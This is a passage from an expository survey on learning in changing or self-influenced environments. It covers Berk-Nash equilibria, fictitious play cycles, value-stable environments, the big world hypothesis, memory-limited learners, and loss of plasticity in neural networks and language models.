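Berk's theorem identifies the model a learner settles on when the data come from a fixed law. Esponda and Pouzo extended this idea in 2016 to learners whose actions affect the data. In their Berk-Nash equilibrium, the learner's actions are optimal under its belief, and the belief gives weight only to the models closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence, measured on the data those actions produce.

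Both outcomes of the self-confirming case are Berk-Nash equilibria. When the learner always takes action 2, B is the closer model, and action 2 is the best choice under B. Action 1 produces no data, so the truth about it does not matter. An older concept, Fudenberg and Levine's self-confirming equilibrium, also allows wrong beliefs about actions that nobody takes, but requires correct beliefs about the others. B wrongly predicts a reward of 1 from action 2, which the learner takes at every step, so only the Berk-Nash concept applies.

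In the self-defeating case, each action makes the other model look better, so an equilibrium exists only if the learner randomizes its actions. In that equilibrium, the learner takes action 1 two-thirds of the time, which makes both models equally close to the truth, and gives each model a probability of one half, which makes it indifferent between the actions. Thompson sampling also takes action 1 two-thirds of the time, but its belief keeps changing. Dai and colleagues therefore place this regime outside the Berk-Nash framework, which describes fixed beliefs.

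Economists already knew of such cycles. Nyarko showed in 1991 that a monopolist with a wrong model of demand can switch its price back and forth forever. Dai and colleagues show in an application how this can happen under Thompson sampling. Suppose a firm has no production costs, and its sales at price p average 12 − 2p, with noise of variance 1. The firm underestimates how strongly buyers respond to price, and considers only the models 10 − p and 6 − p. The most profitable price is 5 under the high-demand model and 3 under the low-demand model.

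At a price of 5, average sales are 2, which is closer to the low-demand model's prediction of 1 than to the high-demand model's prediction of 5. At a price of 3, average sales are 6, which is closer to the high-demand model's prediction of 7 than to the low-demand model's prediction of 3. Sales at each price therefore support the model under which the other price is optimal. The two effects are equally strong, so the firm switches between the prices forever, charging each half of the time, even though demand never changes. The lower price is the best possible one and earns 18 on average, while the higher price earns 10, so the firm's average regret is 4 per period.

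If the firm instead overestimates the response to price, this cycle cannot occur. The firm then settles on one of its two prices, which may be the worse one.

Permanent cycling among all the models becomes less likely as their number grows. For such cycling to last, some mixture of the models' recommended actions has to leave all the log-odds unchanged on average. Dai and colleagues show that if the direction of the evidence under each action is random and symmetric, such a mixture exists for m models with probability 2^(1−m), which is 50 per cent for two models and about 0.2 per cent for ten. A learner with many models usually eliminates most of them, but it may still cycle among the few that remain.

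### Learners that move their own target

In the pricing example demand is fixed, but in a market the sellers' forecasts can change the price they are forecasting. Suppose many farmers use the same forecast m of next year's price. If they expect a high price, they plant more, which lowers the price. If the price is 10 − m plus noise, a forecast of 5 is correct on average.

If the farmers expect last year's price and start with a forecast of 0, the price without noise alternates between 10 and 0 forever. If they instead forecast the average of all past prices, the price is 10, then 0, then 5, where it stays. Averaging assumes that the mean price is fixed, which is wrong while the farmers are learning, but it leads them to the right forecast.

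The general case is a price of a + cm plus noise, where c measures the effect of the forecast. The correct forecast is a/(1 − c), and the update at step t multiplies the average error by

1 − (1 − c)/t.

The plain average therefore converges if c is below 1, as in the farmers' case, where c is −1. A value of c between 0 and 1 describes a market in which people who expect a high price buy early and so raise it. Convergence can then be extremely slow. With c = 0.9, almost a quarter of the initial error remains after a million steps. If c is above 1, the error keeps growing.

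In 1989 Marcet and Sargent proved a general convergence result for economies in which people forecast by least squares. People act on the law they believe governs prices and other variables, and their actions determine the actual law. The theorem replaces the learning process with a differential equation in which the believed law moves towards the actual one. If this equation is stable around a law that holds when people believe it, least-squares learning can converge to that law, under conditions that include keeping the estimates within a suitable region.

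The systematic movement in the farmers' market comes from the learners themselves, so it stops when they stop adjusting their forecasts, unlike the movement of a random walk. With a constant gain α, the forecasts still settle around the correct value if α(1 − c) lies between 0 and 2, but they keep jittering. For the farmers, this condition allows any gain below 1.

### Fictitious play

A game with two learners is a similar case, because each player's learning changes the other's environment. In fictitious play, which Brown proposed in 1951, each player assumes that the opponent draws every action from a fixed distribution. The player estimates this distribution from how often the opponent has taken each action, then plays the best response to it.

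In fictitious play, each player assumes that the opponent's moves come from a fixed distribution, which is wrong because the opponent is also adapting. Robinson nevertheless proved in 1951 that in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the share of rounds in which each player uses each move converges to an equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. The players produce ever longer runs of heads and tails, but a run after t rounds lasts only about √t rounds. Later runs therefore make up a smaller share of the history, and the share of heads approaches one half. The players' forecasts of the next move can still be poor, because during a run of several hundred heads the opponent expects heads only about half the time.

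In 1964, Shapley found a game in which the shares never converge. In one version, each player has three options, arranged in a circle. The row player earns 1 if both choose the same option, and the column player earns 1 if it chooses the option that follows the row player's. All other payoffs are zero. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each option a third of the time.

Suppose both players start with option 1. The column player soon switches to option 2, and the row player follows once option 2 becomes the column player's most frequent choice. The column player then waits until option 2 is also the row player's most frequent choice before switching to option 3. The waits grow because new observations have to outweigh an ever longer history. In the long run, each wait is about 1.47 times as long as the last.

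The growing waits resemble the blocks of the doubling-block coin, but here two static learners create the schedule for each other. Each option's share keeps swinging between about 13 and 59 per cent and never settles at a third.

However, the cycle does not harm the players. In every round, one player earns 1, and each player's long-run average is between 0.41 and 0.59 per round, compared with a third in equilibrium.

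### Actions that cannot be undone

All the learners so far could have recovered from a mistake. The physician stuck near the standard dose, for example, could have tried a different one. In other environments, a single action can permanently rule out good results. Suppose a learner must choose between two doors that look the same. One leads to a reward of 1 at every step, the other leads to no reward, and the learner cannot go back. No learner can be sure of getting the best long-run reward, however much it observes after choosing.

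Ryabko and Hutter (2006), in *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*, give a condition that excludes such traps. They make no assumption about states, and the next observation and reward may depend on the whole history. They compare two agents. One has acted optimally from the start. The other has taken k arbitrary actions and only then finds out what the environment is. Let R* be the optimal agent's expected reward over the next n steps, and R the latecomer's actual reward. The environment is value-stable if, for every ε > 0 and every history of k steps, the latecomer has a policy for which

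P(R* − R > d(k) + εn) ≤ φ(n).

The functions d and φ may depend on ε but not on the details of the history. The allowance d(k) must grow more slowly than k, and the sum of φ(n) over all n must be finite. These conditions mean that the latecomer can catch up almost completely, and the loss from the first k steps becomes negligible compared with k as k grows.

Many environments meet this condition. One example is a Markov environment with finitely many states, where some policy keeps visiting every state. The latecomer only has to get back to a good state, which takes a limited time on average however long it has been acting badly. Ryabko and Hutter describe another environment, with infinitely many slot machines in a row, where the learner can play the current machine, move one machine further or return towards the start. The optimal agent can move along the row so slowly that after k steps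 it has passed at most √k machines, so a latecomer needs only about √k moves to catch up. After 10,000 steps, that is about 100 moves, or 1 per cent of the time so far.

Ryabko and Hutter prove that for any countable list of value-stable environments, there is one policy that achieves the best possible long-run average reward in every environment on the list. The policy works roughly as follows:

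1. It selects the first environment on the list that the data have not ruled out, and acts optimally for that environment until its average reward is close to the promised level.
2. It then selects another environment that promises a higher average reward and tries the policy that would be optimal there.
3. If the higher reward does not arrive, the result is evidence against the second environment. If it does arrive, it is evidence against the first.
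4. If neither can be ruled out yet, the policy returns to the first environment's policy for a longer time and then repeats the trial.

The policy tests each environment by dividing the history's probability under that environment by its probability under a mixture of all the environments. If the ratio falls below a threshold, the policy drops the environment. It lowers the threshold over time so that it eventually keeps the true environment.

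In a value-stable environment, one of these trials may interrupt good behaviour, but the reward lost in recovering from it grows more slowly than the time that has passed. By waiting long enough between trials, the learner can make their effect on its average reward as small as it likes. It can therefore keep testing more promising environments forever and still achieve the best average reward in the true one.

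The theorem does not bound how long this takes. It also requires a countable list of possible environments. Such a list can include every environment that a computer program can describe but not, for example, all Markov environments with arbitrary real-valued probabilities. Some such limit is necessary because no single policy can learn every value-stable environment. For example, every environment where the task is to predict a fixed sequence is value-stable, since a wrong guess does not affect later rewards, but every deterministic rule has a sequence on which it is always wrong.

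Ryabko and Hutter show with an example that the reward lost during recovery must grow more slowly than k. The learner has two actions, a and b. In the basic environment, a always gives a reward of 1 and b always gives 0. In each of the other environments, a also gives 1, but b gives 2 once the learner has taken a at least s times and has taken b more times in a row than it has taken a in total. The number s differs between environments.

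None of these environments contains a trap, because whatever the learner has done, it can still reach the reward of 2 by taking b often enough. But after 1,000 uses of a, it must take b 1,001 times in a row, and only the last use gives a reward. If the learner is in the basic environment, this test lowers its average reward to about one half. The failed test also does not rule out that s is 2,000, which the learner can test only after more uses of a and an even longer run of b.

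No policy can achieve the best long-run average reward in all of these environments, even though every mistake can be corrected. A learner that stops testing misses the reward of 2 in some of them, while the average reward of one that never stops testing repeatedly falls to one half or less in the basic environment, where always taking a would earn 1.

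## Should a learner too small for its environment ever stop learning?

A learner too small to represent the law its environment follows may have to keep adjusting its answer even if that law never changes. In *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (2007), Sutton, Koop and Silver reported problems of this kind on which a learner that tracks does better than any that converges.

### A world that never changes

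Their simplest example is the Black and White problem. *Investigating Experience* (Koop, 2008) gives detailed results for a world of the same kind, a ring of twenty places where ten in a row are black and the other ten are white. At each step the learner either moves to a neighbouring place at random or looks at the colour of its current place. Before each look, it must estimate the probability of seeing black.

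The learner can adjust only a single number w, from which it calculates its probability of black, y = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). After each look it makes the update

new w = old w + gain × (s − y),

where s is 1 for black and 0 for white. The gain acts on w and not directly on the probability, so it can be larger than 1. In the long run the learner sees the two colours equally often. The best fixed value of w is therefore 0, which means a forecast of 50 per cent and a log loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, per look. A learner whose gain shrinks in the usual way ends up there.

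A learner with a constant gain of 4 behaves quite differently. If it starts at 50 per cent and sees black, its forecast rises to 88 per cent, and a second black raises it to 92 per cent. If the next place it sees is white, the forecast falls to 23 per cent. Koop tested a range of constant gains in 30 runs of 200,000 steps each, counting only the second half of each run. The best results were:

| Chance of looking at each step | Chance that two looks in a row show the same colour | Loss of the best fixed forecast | Loss with the best constant gain |
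|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 98% | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 94% | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 87% | 0.69 | 0.45 |

The second column follows from the random walk, because each move has a one-in-ten chance of crossing from one colour to the other. The best gain was 8 in the first row and 4 in the others. Much larger gains did worse than the fixed forecast, because they push w so far in one direction that the learner needs many looks to change its forecast after crossing into the other colour.

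### Why the best answer moves

Koop calls the property that makes this possible temporal coherence, meaning that what the learner observes now resembles what it will observe soon. The learner's model leaves out its position on the ring. The value of w that best predicts the next few looks is high when the learner is deep in the black half and low when it is in the white half. The best local value therefore changes as the learner walks, even though the ring and the law of the walk stay the same.

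A learner could exploit the same coherence with a fixed rule that remembers only the last colour it saw and always gives that colour the probability in the second column. Its loss would be 0.10, 0.22 or 0.39 nats per look, which is equal to or slightly lower than the tracking learner's. Only its one bit of memory would change. The tracking learner has nowhere else to store the last colour, so it uses w, but unlike the fixed rule it doesn't need to know the frequencies in advance. Its success shows that a small learner should keep taking in new observations, but not whether it should store them in its parameters or in a separate memory.

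Old observations also become less useful while the learner isn't looking, because it may have wandered into the other half. Koop added a decay that multiplies w by a factor below 1 at every step, which pulls the forecast back towards 50 per cent. The decay reduced the loss when the learner looked on only a fifth of the steps, made little difference when it looked on half, and did not help when it looked on four-fifths.

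Koop gives a fuller account of the second example from 2007, the game of Go on a 5 by 5 board. Both players estimated the chance of winning from a weighted sum of patterns of stones. The converging player learned one set of weights from 250,000 games against itself and then kept them fixed. The tracking player began each game with random weights and, before every move, retrained them on 10,000 simulated games that started from the current position. It usually had less training in total, yet it won 62.5 per cent of 200 games when the patterns covered single points, 80.5 per cent with patterns of up to 2 by 2, and 86.5 per cent with patterns of up to 3 by 3.

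In one position from these games, the converging player puts a stone in the centre, which is usually a good move, but the winning move is in a corner. The tracking player finds the winning move because its weights only have to be right for the rest of this game. Some of the tracking player's advantage may come from the simulations themselves, since they let it look ahead from the current position and the converging player never looked ahead.

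Keeping some weights fixed can still help. A later program by Silver played 9 by 9 Go against the program GnuGo at its weakest setting. It won 5 per cent of its games using only long-term weights, 18 per cent using only weights learned during the game, and 32 per cent using both.

### Will larger learners outgrow the problem?

A slightly larger learner could master the ring by keeping a probability for each of the twenty places. Researchers disagree about how often enlarging the learner will work outside such examples. One view, which Javed and Sutton named the big world hypothesis in 2024, holds that in many problems the environment is far larger than the learner. According to *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025), a learner in such a world may lack the capacity for the best fixed solution and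 should keep updating an approximate one.

Faster computers may not close the gap between a learner and its environment, because they can also make the environment more complex. A trader with a larger model faces other traders whose models have grown too, and better sensors produce more data to explain. A learner's history also grows without limit, so a fixed memory cannot hold all of it. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues point out that even a plain average eventually needs more storage than a fixed memory has. After t coin tosses, the number of heads can take t + 1 values, so storing the exact count takes about 20 bits after a million tosses and 30 after a billion.

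The opposing view is that larger models will eventually represent the world well enough to stop learning, or nearly stop. Its supporters can point to the steady gains from training larger models on more text. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues also cite experiments in which larger neural networks forgot less and stayed better able to learn. Many practical tasks may also be like the electricity market with two seasons, where a large enough network eventually settles. And a network can fail for reasons other than too little capacity. A small network trained to copy a large one's outputs typically does much better than it would if trained on the original data, so it must have had room for a better solution than the one it found from that data.

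The evidence from scaling does not settle the dispute, because error that falls steadily with size fits both views. As the error falls, a learner may become good enough for a given purpose, but until it reaches zero, a larger learner would have learned something the smaller one has not. The answer then depends largely on how fast the error falls with size and how much error the task can tolerate.

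### Forgetting and implasticity

Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues make the question precise with a limit on memory. Let Hₜ be the whole history of observations up to step t and Uₜ the agent state. The learner has capacity c if

I(Hₜ ; Uₜ) ≤ c at every step,

so its state holds at most c nats of information about the past. Its error is

L = lim sup (1/T) Σ E[D(P(Xₜ₊₁ | Hₜ) ‖ P(Xₜ₊₁ | Uₜ))],

with the sum running over the first T steps. This is the average extra log loss from predicting the next observation with the agent state instead of the whole history. Randomness that nobody could predict from the history does not count as error.

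The error is provably the long-run average of two quantities, forgetting and implasticity. Forgetting is the information about the future that was in the old agent state but is in neither the new state nor the newest observation. Implasticity is the information about the future that was in an observation but that the learner failed to store in its state.

Both can be calculated for the earlier chain of bits, in which each bit differs from the last with probability 0.1. A learner with one bit of memory has zero error if it always stores the latest bit, because older bits add nothing to the forecast. If it keeps the first bit forever, its predictions eventually become no better than a coin toss. Its error is then 0.37 nats per step, all of it implasticity.

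Losing a fact that will never matter again adds no error, so it doesn't count as forgetting in this sense. The usual tests of forgetting instead measure how well a network still performs its old tasks. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues propose to judge a learner by its long-run average reward under a limit on computation per step, which also doesn't penalize it for losing knowledge it will no longer need. Under this standard, even forgetting something useful can do little harm if the learner can relearn it quickly, as when a programmer relearns a forgotten language for a year-long project.

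The proof that a learner loses something by stopping is short. If the environment is non-stationary relative to the learner, new observations keep carrying information about later ones that its state lacks. A state that no longer changes still lacks this information after each observation, and the missing information is exactly the implasticity. (For the average error to stay above zero, such observations must not become ever rarer.)

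Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues also define how fast error should fall with capacity in a big world. Let L(c) be the smallest error that any learner with capacity c can achieve. An environment is k-complex if L(c) stays within constant factors of 1/cᵏ. With k = 1, ten times the capacity cuts the error to about a tenth. With k = 0.1, halving the error takes about a thousand times the capacity. In many classical statistical problems, the error falls exponentially, so adding capacity to a learner of moderate size barely reduces its error.

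To find an environment with such a power law, they trained networks on Rule 110, with the learner seeing only half of the row of cells. For predictions many steps ahead, doubling the size of the network roughly halved its error, which suggests a k of about 1. This trend cannot continue for long in the version they simulated, because an exact predictor needs only the rule's eight entries and the current values of all 32 cells. The measured curve therefore reflects how much a network of a given size learned from its training, and is little evidence of the minimum capacity the task requires. The full power law would need something closer to the infinite row that their simulation approximates.

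### When a small learner can stop

The proof about stopping compares a learner that has stopped with one that remembers everything. Another learner of the same size might do no better than the one that stopped. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge an exception when all parts of the history are equally informative about the future, because replacing old information with new may then be no better than ignoring the new.

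Suppose a coin lands heads either 70 or 30 per cent of the time, with equal prior probability, and its bias never changes. A learner with one bit of memory can keep the first toss for ever or always keep the latest one. Either toss indicates the correct bias with probability 0.7, so both learners have the same error, 0.069 nats per toss. This error is entirely implasticity for the learner that keeps the first toss and entirely forgetting for the one that keeps the latest.

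Stopping can be optimal even in a k-complex environment. One example is an environment with infinitely many yes-or-no questions whose answers were fixed at random at the start. At each step one question appears together with its answer, and question i appears with probability proportional to 1/i². The learner has to assign probabilities to all possible question-answer pairs in advance. If it has room for c answers, it should store those to the c most common questions. The remaining questions come up on about 0.6/c of steps, so the error falls as 1/c and the environment is 1-complex. The environment is also non-stationary relative to the learner, because the answer to a rare question would help if that question came up again. But once the learner has stored the c most common answers, any new answer would replace a more useful one, so it may as well stop learning.

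Now suppose the questions come in runs, so that each question has a 0.9 probability of being the same as the last. A learner with room for 100 answers that stores the 100 most common ones and then stops learning will lack the answer on about 0.6 per cent of steps. If it gives up ten of them to make room for the latest question and its answer, that share falls to about 0.07 per cent. There are as many questions as before, and each comes up as often as before in the long run. Continued learning is worthwhile because of the order of the questions, as it was on the ring.

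Coherence is not the only reason to go on, however. With a little more memory, a learner should keep going even when it watches the unchanging coin. Give it five memory states in a row. It starts in the middle, moves one state up after heads and one down after tails, and takes the upper end to mean that the coin favours heads and the lower end that it favours tails. If it stops for good when it first reaches an end, it is wrong with probability

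1/(1 + (7/3)²), or 15.5 per cent.

Suppose instead that it can leave an end again, but ignores nearly all contrary tosses there and moves only after a very small random fraction of them. It then spends almost all its time at one end or the other. In the long run it is at the wrong one with probability close to

1/(1 + (7/3)⁴), or 3.3 per cent.

Every toss is equally informative, but the learner that never stops can recover from an unlucky start. Hellman and Cover showed in 1970 that no rule with five memory states can get below this limit in the long run.

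Leung, an economist, studied learners with finitely many memory states and classified their worlds as small or big by comparing the number of possible states of the world, N, with the number of memory states, M. In a small world, where N is small compared with M, the best rule reaches nearly the same conclusions as Bayesian updating. As N grows relative to M, the best rule departs further from Bayesian updating. In a big world, the best use of a limited memory can include ignoring some of the evidence or staying overconfident.

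Endless learning cannot make up for having too few memory states. A learner with M memory states can give at most M different answers. If there are N equally likely possibilities and N is larger than M, the learner must be wrong with probability at least 1 − M/N, however long it observes. With five memory states and ten possibilities, the probability of error is at least one half.

### What it means to have stopped

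On the ring, the learner that remembers the last colour never stops changing its forecast, but it always follows the same rule. In 2023, Abel and colleagues proposed two definitions of convergence for a learner with limited memory.

Under one definition, a learner has converged once the smallest number of internal states that could produce all its future behaviour can no longer fall. The learner that remembers the last colour always needs two states, so it has converged from the beginning. A plain average stored with finite precision can take many values at first, but its gain eventually becomes too small to change the stored number, and from then on one state is enough. More surprisingly, the tracking learner on the ring also converges by this definition if it stores w with finite precision. After an initial period it keeps returning to the same set of values, and the number of states it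 needs stays constant.

Under the other definition, a learner has converged if its performance changes only when its internal state does. A learner can converge in the first sense but not in this one. For example, a learner that always outputs zero needs only one internal state, so it meets the first definition. But if its target follows a random walk, its errors grow while its state stays the same.

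The claim that a small learner should never stop depends on what "stopping" means. In the formulation of Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, a learner has stopped when nothing in its agent state changes, so a network with fixed weights that keeps a running memory of recent observations has not stopped. Their theorem therefore does not by itself show that the weights should keep changing. Any reason to keep changing them has to come from limits on the running memory, as it does for the network too small to hold both seasons' price patterns.

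### A learner inside its environment

A limit such as c is somewhat arbitrary, since a designer could raise it. Lewandowski and colleagues derive a limit from the fact that a real learner is part of its environment. They consider environments that can run any computer program and in which every small part changes by the same local rule. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. A program running in such a grid can be an agent, with some cells serving as its inputs, some as its outputs and some as its internal state.

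This agent occupies finitely many cells of an infinite grid, however large it is. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that, if the agent's input cells separate its internal state from the rest of the grid, it interacts with the rest as if acting in an environment with a hidden state. Its capacity is at most the size of its internal state, so it can never produce every sequence of inputs and outputs.

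By itself, this does not show that the agent should keep learning. An agent in an infinite grid could have a very simple task, such as always outputting zero. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore also propose an objective, which they call interactivity. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs the sequence x, and K(x | y) the length of the shortest one that does so when given y. The interactivity of an agent's behaviour is

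K(future) − K(future | past),

where the behaviour includes both inputs and outputs. It is low if the future is simple, as when the agent repeats one action, because both terms are then small. It is also low if the future is random, because the past does not help to describe it and both terms are large. High interactivity requires a future that is complex but that the past makes predictable.

They suggest, speculatively, that interactivity measures a capability for continual adaptation. But suppose an agent stores 1,000 random bits and outputs them repeatedly. Describing the next 1,000 bits from scratch takes a program of about 1,000 bits, but only a very short one given the past. The agent's interactivity over that horizon is therefore close to 1,000 bits, although it has learned nothing since the first repetition.

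The practical version of the objective avoids this problem. No algorithm can compute K in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues replace it with prediction error. They compare two copies of the agent's predictor, one frozen and one still learning, on the same future behaviour. Interactivity is the frozen copy's total squared error minus the learning copy's. A repeated string soon stops adding to interactivity because the frozen copy can predict it too.

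For this version they prove that an agent is limited by its capacity and that an agent that stops learning does worse than it could. The second part follows almost directly from the objective, because if the predictor stops changing, the two copies are the same and the difference is zero. The theorem provides a task on which stopping is always a mistake, but it does not show that ordinary tasks, such as predicting prices or winning games, are like this.

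In the experiment, the agent observed only its own actions. To score well, it had to act in ways that its predictor could not yet predict but could learn to. Agents that chose their actions with a deep linear network, whose layers only add and scale their inputs, kept doing this throughout the test. They produced slowly changing waves, and deeper networks reached higher scores. When the layers also contained a simple nonlinear step, as in most modern networks, the agent lost the ability to keep learning, even though its objective still rewarded learning. Its score collapsed and its actions lost any predictable pattern.

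## Do neural networks keep up with changing data?

Neural networks can fail to keep up with changing data even when, as is common, they learn by gradient descent with a learning rate that stays above zero. Constant-gain learners also keep their learning rate above zero, but the guarantee that they can follow a slowly moving target requires every update to shrink the distance to the target by at least a fixed factor. In a deep network, the effect of an update also depends on the current weights, and training can leave the weights in a state where further updates achieve little or nothing.

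### How a constant gain can stop working

The smallest deep network has two weights, v and w, and outputs their product. Suppose it follows a target θ by gradient descent on half the squared error, with learning rate α. If the error is e = θ − vw, an update adds αew to v and αev to w. For small steps, this changes the output by about

α(v² + w²)e.

The effective gain is therefore α(v² + w²), not α, so two networks with the same output can differ greatly in how well they learn. With α = 0.1, a network with v = w = 1 has an effective gain of 0.2. A network with v = 10 and w = 0.1 gives the same output, but its effective gain is about 10, so if the target moves by 0.1, the output moves by about 1. If both weights are 0.01, the effective gain is only 0.00002.

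Most modern networks also apply a nonlinear step between layers. A common one, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, which makes the output v × max(0, w). Suppose v = w = 1 and the target jumps from 1 to −10. The error is −11, and a single update moves both weights to −0.1. Because w is now negative, the output and both gradients are zero, so the output stays at zero permanently, even if the target returns to 1 at the next step. Without the ReLU, the effective gain would fall to 0.002, but the weights would grow again, and after 34 steps the output would be within 10 per cent of the target.

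A real network has many units, so losing one does little harm. But if training gradually disables many of them, the network may become unable to learn from new data. Researchers call this "loss of plasticity". It differs from forgetting because it can occur even when nothing the network learned earlier still matters.

### Two thousand tasks of equal difficulty

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known demonstration. It used ImageNet, a database of labelled photographs, and treated each pair of classes as a separate task, such as telling cats from houses. The network trained 250 times on the same 1,200 images of one pair, then classified 200 new ones. It then moved on to another pair, keeping all its weights except those of the output layer. Later tasks were no harder than earlier ones, and the network never returned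 to an old task, so a fall in accuracy could only mean that it was learning less well.

On early tasks, the network classified up to 88 per cent of the test images correctly. At every learning rate shown, its accuracy by the 2,000th task was close to that of a linear network or lower. An earlier version of the work, *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports a fall from 89 to 77 per cent. Well-tuned networks typically improved at first and then got worse, so a short experiment could have missed the decline.

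In a second experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained an image classifier on five classes, then added five more at a time until it had 100, training it at each stage on all the classes so far. At every stage, they also trained a new network from scratch on the same images. The original network did better at first, but it fell behind the new ones after 40 classes and was 5 per cent less accurate by the end. Both had the same data, so the difference must come from the original network's training history.

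The third experiment used a simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk by reinforcement learning. When the friction of the floor changed every two million steps, PPO, a standard algorithm, did worse and worse after the first change. PPO also failed when the friction stayed the same. Its performance rose for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed in every episode. Even with constant friction, the robot's data changed because its experiences depended on how it walked.

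### Causes and remedies

As the networks lost plasticity, their weights grew, many units became almost inactive, and the remaining units became more alike. Methods that acted on these symptoms helped. L2 regularization, which pulls all weights towards zero at every step, let the ImageNet network keep improving for at least 5,000 tasks. Shrink and Perturb, which also adds small random changes to the weights, worked well too. Several popular techniques, including the Adam optimizer and dropout, made the loss of plasticity worse.

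Dohare and colleagues proposed a further method, continual backpropagation, which occasionally resets the units that contribute least:

1. It measures a unit's contribution by a running average of the size of its output times the total size of its outgoing weights.
2. It gives the unit with the smallest contribution new random incoming weights.
3. It sets that unit's outgoing weights to zero, so that the reset has no immediate effect on what the network outputs.
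4. It protects the unit from another reset for a fixed number of updates.

In the experiment with 100 classes, the method replaced about one of the last layer's 512 units every 200 updates, which was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity. In the two-weight example, it would draw a new w and set v to zero. If the new w is positive, v has a nonzero gradient again and the network can learn.

Dohare and colleagues conclude that only methods that keep adding random variation maintain plasticity indefinitely. Their ImageNet results do not fully support this, because L2 regularization adds no variation and still worked. The evidence is stronger for the walking robot on constant friction, where L2 regularization made the weights so small that the robot could not commit to a good way of walking, while continual backpropagation with slight regularization kept improving. They also chose each method's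 settings by its average accuracy over 5,000 ImageNet tasks, which a learner in use cannot do because it has not yet seen its future tasks.

### Do larger models avoid the problem?

In 2024, Dohare and colleagues considered a systematic study with large language models too expensive. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) studied smaller models of the same kind, with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the table that represents individual words. The models learned to predict text in eight languages, one after another, for up to 48 rounds, with 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) per language in each round. After every round, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight languages, measured how quickly the copy learned, and then discarded it.

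Every model eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest declined from the first round on, but the model with 83 million parameters improved for seven rounds first. The decline began after about

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.827

language periods, where P is the number of parameters. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by about 77 per cent. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens, and for one with seven billion after about 9 trillion. These predictions go far beyond the sizes tested, but Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite some support from a 2025 study by Springer and colleagues. In that study, billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of training, while seven-billion-parameter models showed no consistent decline at 2 trillion.

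The effect was much milder than in the ImageNet experiment, and often smaller than the differences between languages in how much they help a model learn Vietnamese. The formula also gives only the point at which improvement turns into decline. The 27-million-parameter model took 320 billion tokens to become slower at learning than it had been after the first round. Decline is measured against the same model at an earlier time, so a model in decline may still learn Vietnamese faster than a new one would.

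Plasticity loss can occur without changing data. The researchers also trained three of the models on a constant mixture of the eight languages, and these declined too, although the 27-million-parameter model took longer to fall below its starting level (475 billion tokens). Outdated optimizer settings cannot be the cause in the experiment with successive languages, because the researchers reset the optimizer at the start of every language period.

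Inactive units do not fully explain the decline in learning either. In the model with 53 million parameters, more than 95 per cent of the units in one layer became almost inactive. But in the 12-million-parameter model, which had the worst loss, the share of such units stopped rising after the fifth round while learning continued to decline. Weight size and changes in the attention layers (which select what earlier text to use) did not consistently match the decline. All the models trained with weight decay, a close relative of L2 regularization, at a commonly used strength, and it did not prevent the loss. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite 2026 work in which stronger weight decay improved plasticity but made the initial training less effective.

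### Deep linear networks

The two-weight network could recover without the ReLU but not with it. Similarly, in Lewandowski and colleagues' interactivity experiment, agents with deep linear networks kept learning, while those with ReLUs did not.

The predictor was a single matrix that estimated a discounted sum of the agent's future actions from its current action. The policy, the network that chose the actions, adjusted its weights to raise the interactivity of a planned sequence of actions. Interactivity is the amount by which continued learning reduces the matrix's prediction error. For both kinds of policy, the algorithm rescaled the output to keep the actions within a fixed range.

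For the linear policy, adding layers raised the score much more than adding units to each layer. A deep linear network can represent only the same functions as a single layer with enough units, so the extra layers did not allow more complicated behaviour. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest the extra layers let the policy change its linear function more quickly. This explanation is consistent with the two-weight network, where the effective gain depends on the weights.

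The result may not carry over to ordinary tasks. The predictor was linear, which made its learning more stable, so the agent scored well by producing patterns that a linear function can learn. This suits a linear policy. The experiment also did not require the agent to represent anything outside itself. In the ImageNet experiment, a linear network reached only about 77 per cent, well below a deep network that had not yet lost its plasticity. The policy also had to plan around its own predictor's future updates, which is a difficult optimization problem in itself. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore refer only to an apparent loss of plasticity.

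### When the stored data are out of date

A network that can still learn may fall behind because it trains on outdated data. Many reinforcement learners store past experience in a replay buffer and train on samples from it. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the environment changes while the buffer is still full of old experience.

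Prioritized replay, a popular method, more often selects experiences that the network predicts badly. In a fixed environment, these are usually the most informative. After a change, however, the network gradually adapts to the new conditions and then predicts the old experiences badly because they are outdated, so prioritized replay selects them more often. Duan and colleagues propose an alternative that detects changes from the rewards and more often selects old experiences whose estimated value the change has hardly affected.

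One study tested five replay methods with the same learning algorithm on a simulated running robot. Without a change in the environment, all five earned about the same reward, between 11,750 and 11,980. In the 100,000 steps after a large change in friction and joint damping, prioritized replay averaged about 5,200, the study's own method 9,860, and the best of the other three 8,040. The methods differed in how they sampled past experience, so most of the loss under prioritized replay came from its choice of data rather than from the network losing its ability to learn. Each average comes from only five runs.

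### Adapting through context

Developers usually freeze a language model's weights before releasing it. The model can then adapt only through its context, the text it receives as input, which may include instructions, its own earlier actions and their results. The context serves as the model's memory, and the weights determine how the model uses it. Because the weights stay fixed, the model cannot lose plasticity while in use, and clearing the context returns it to its initial state.

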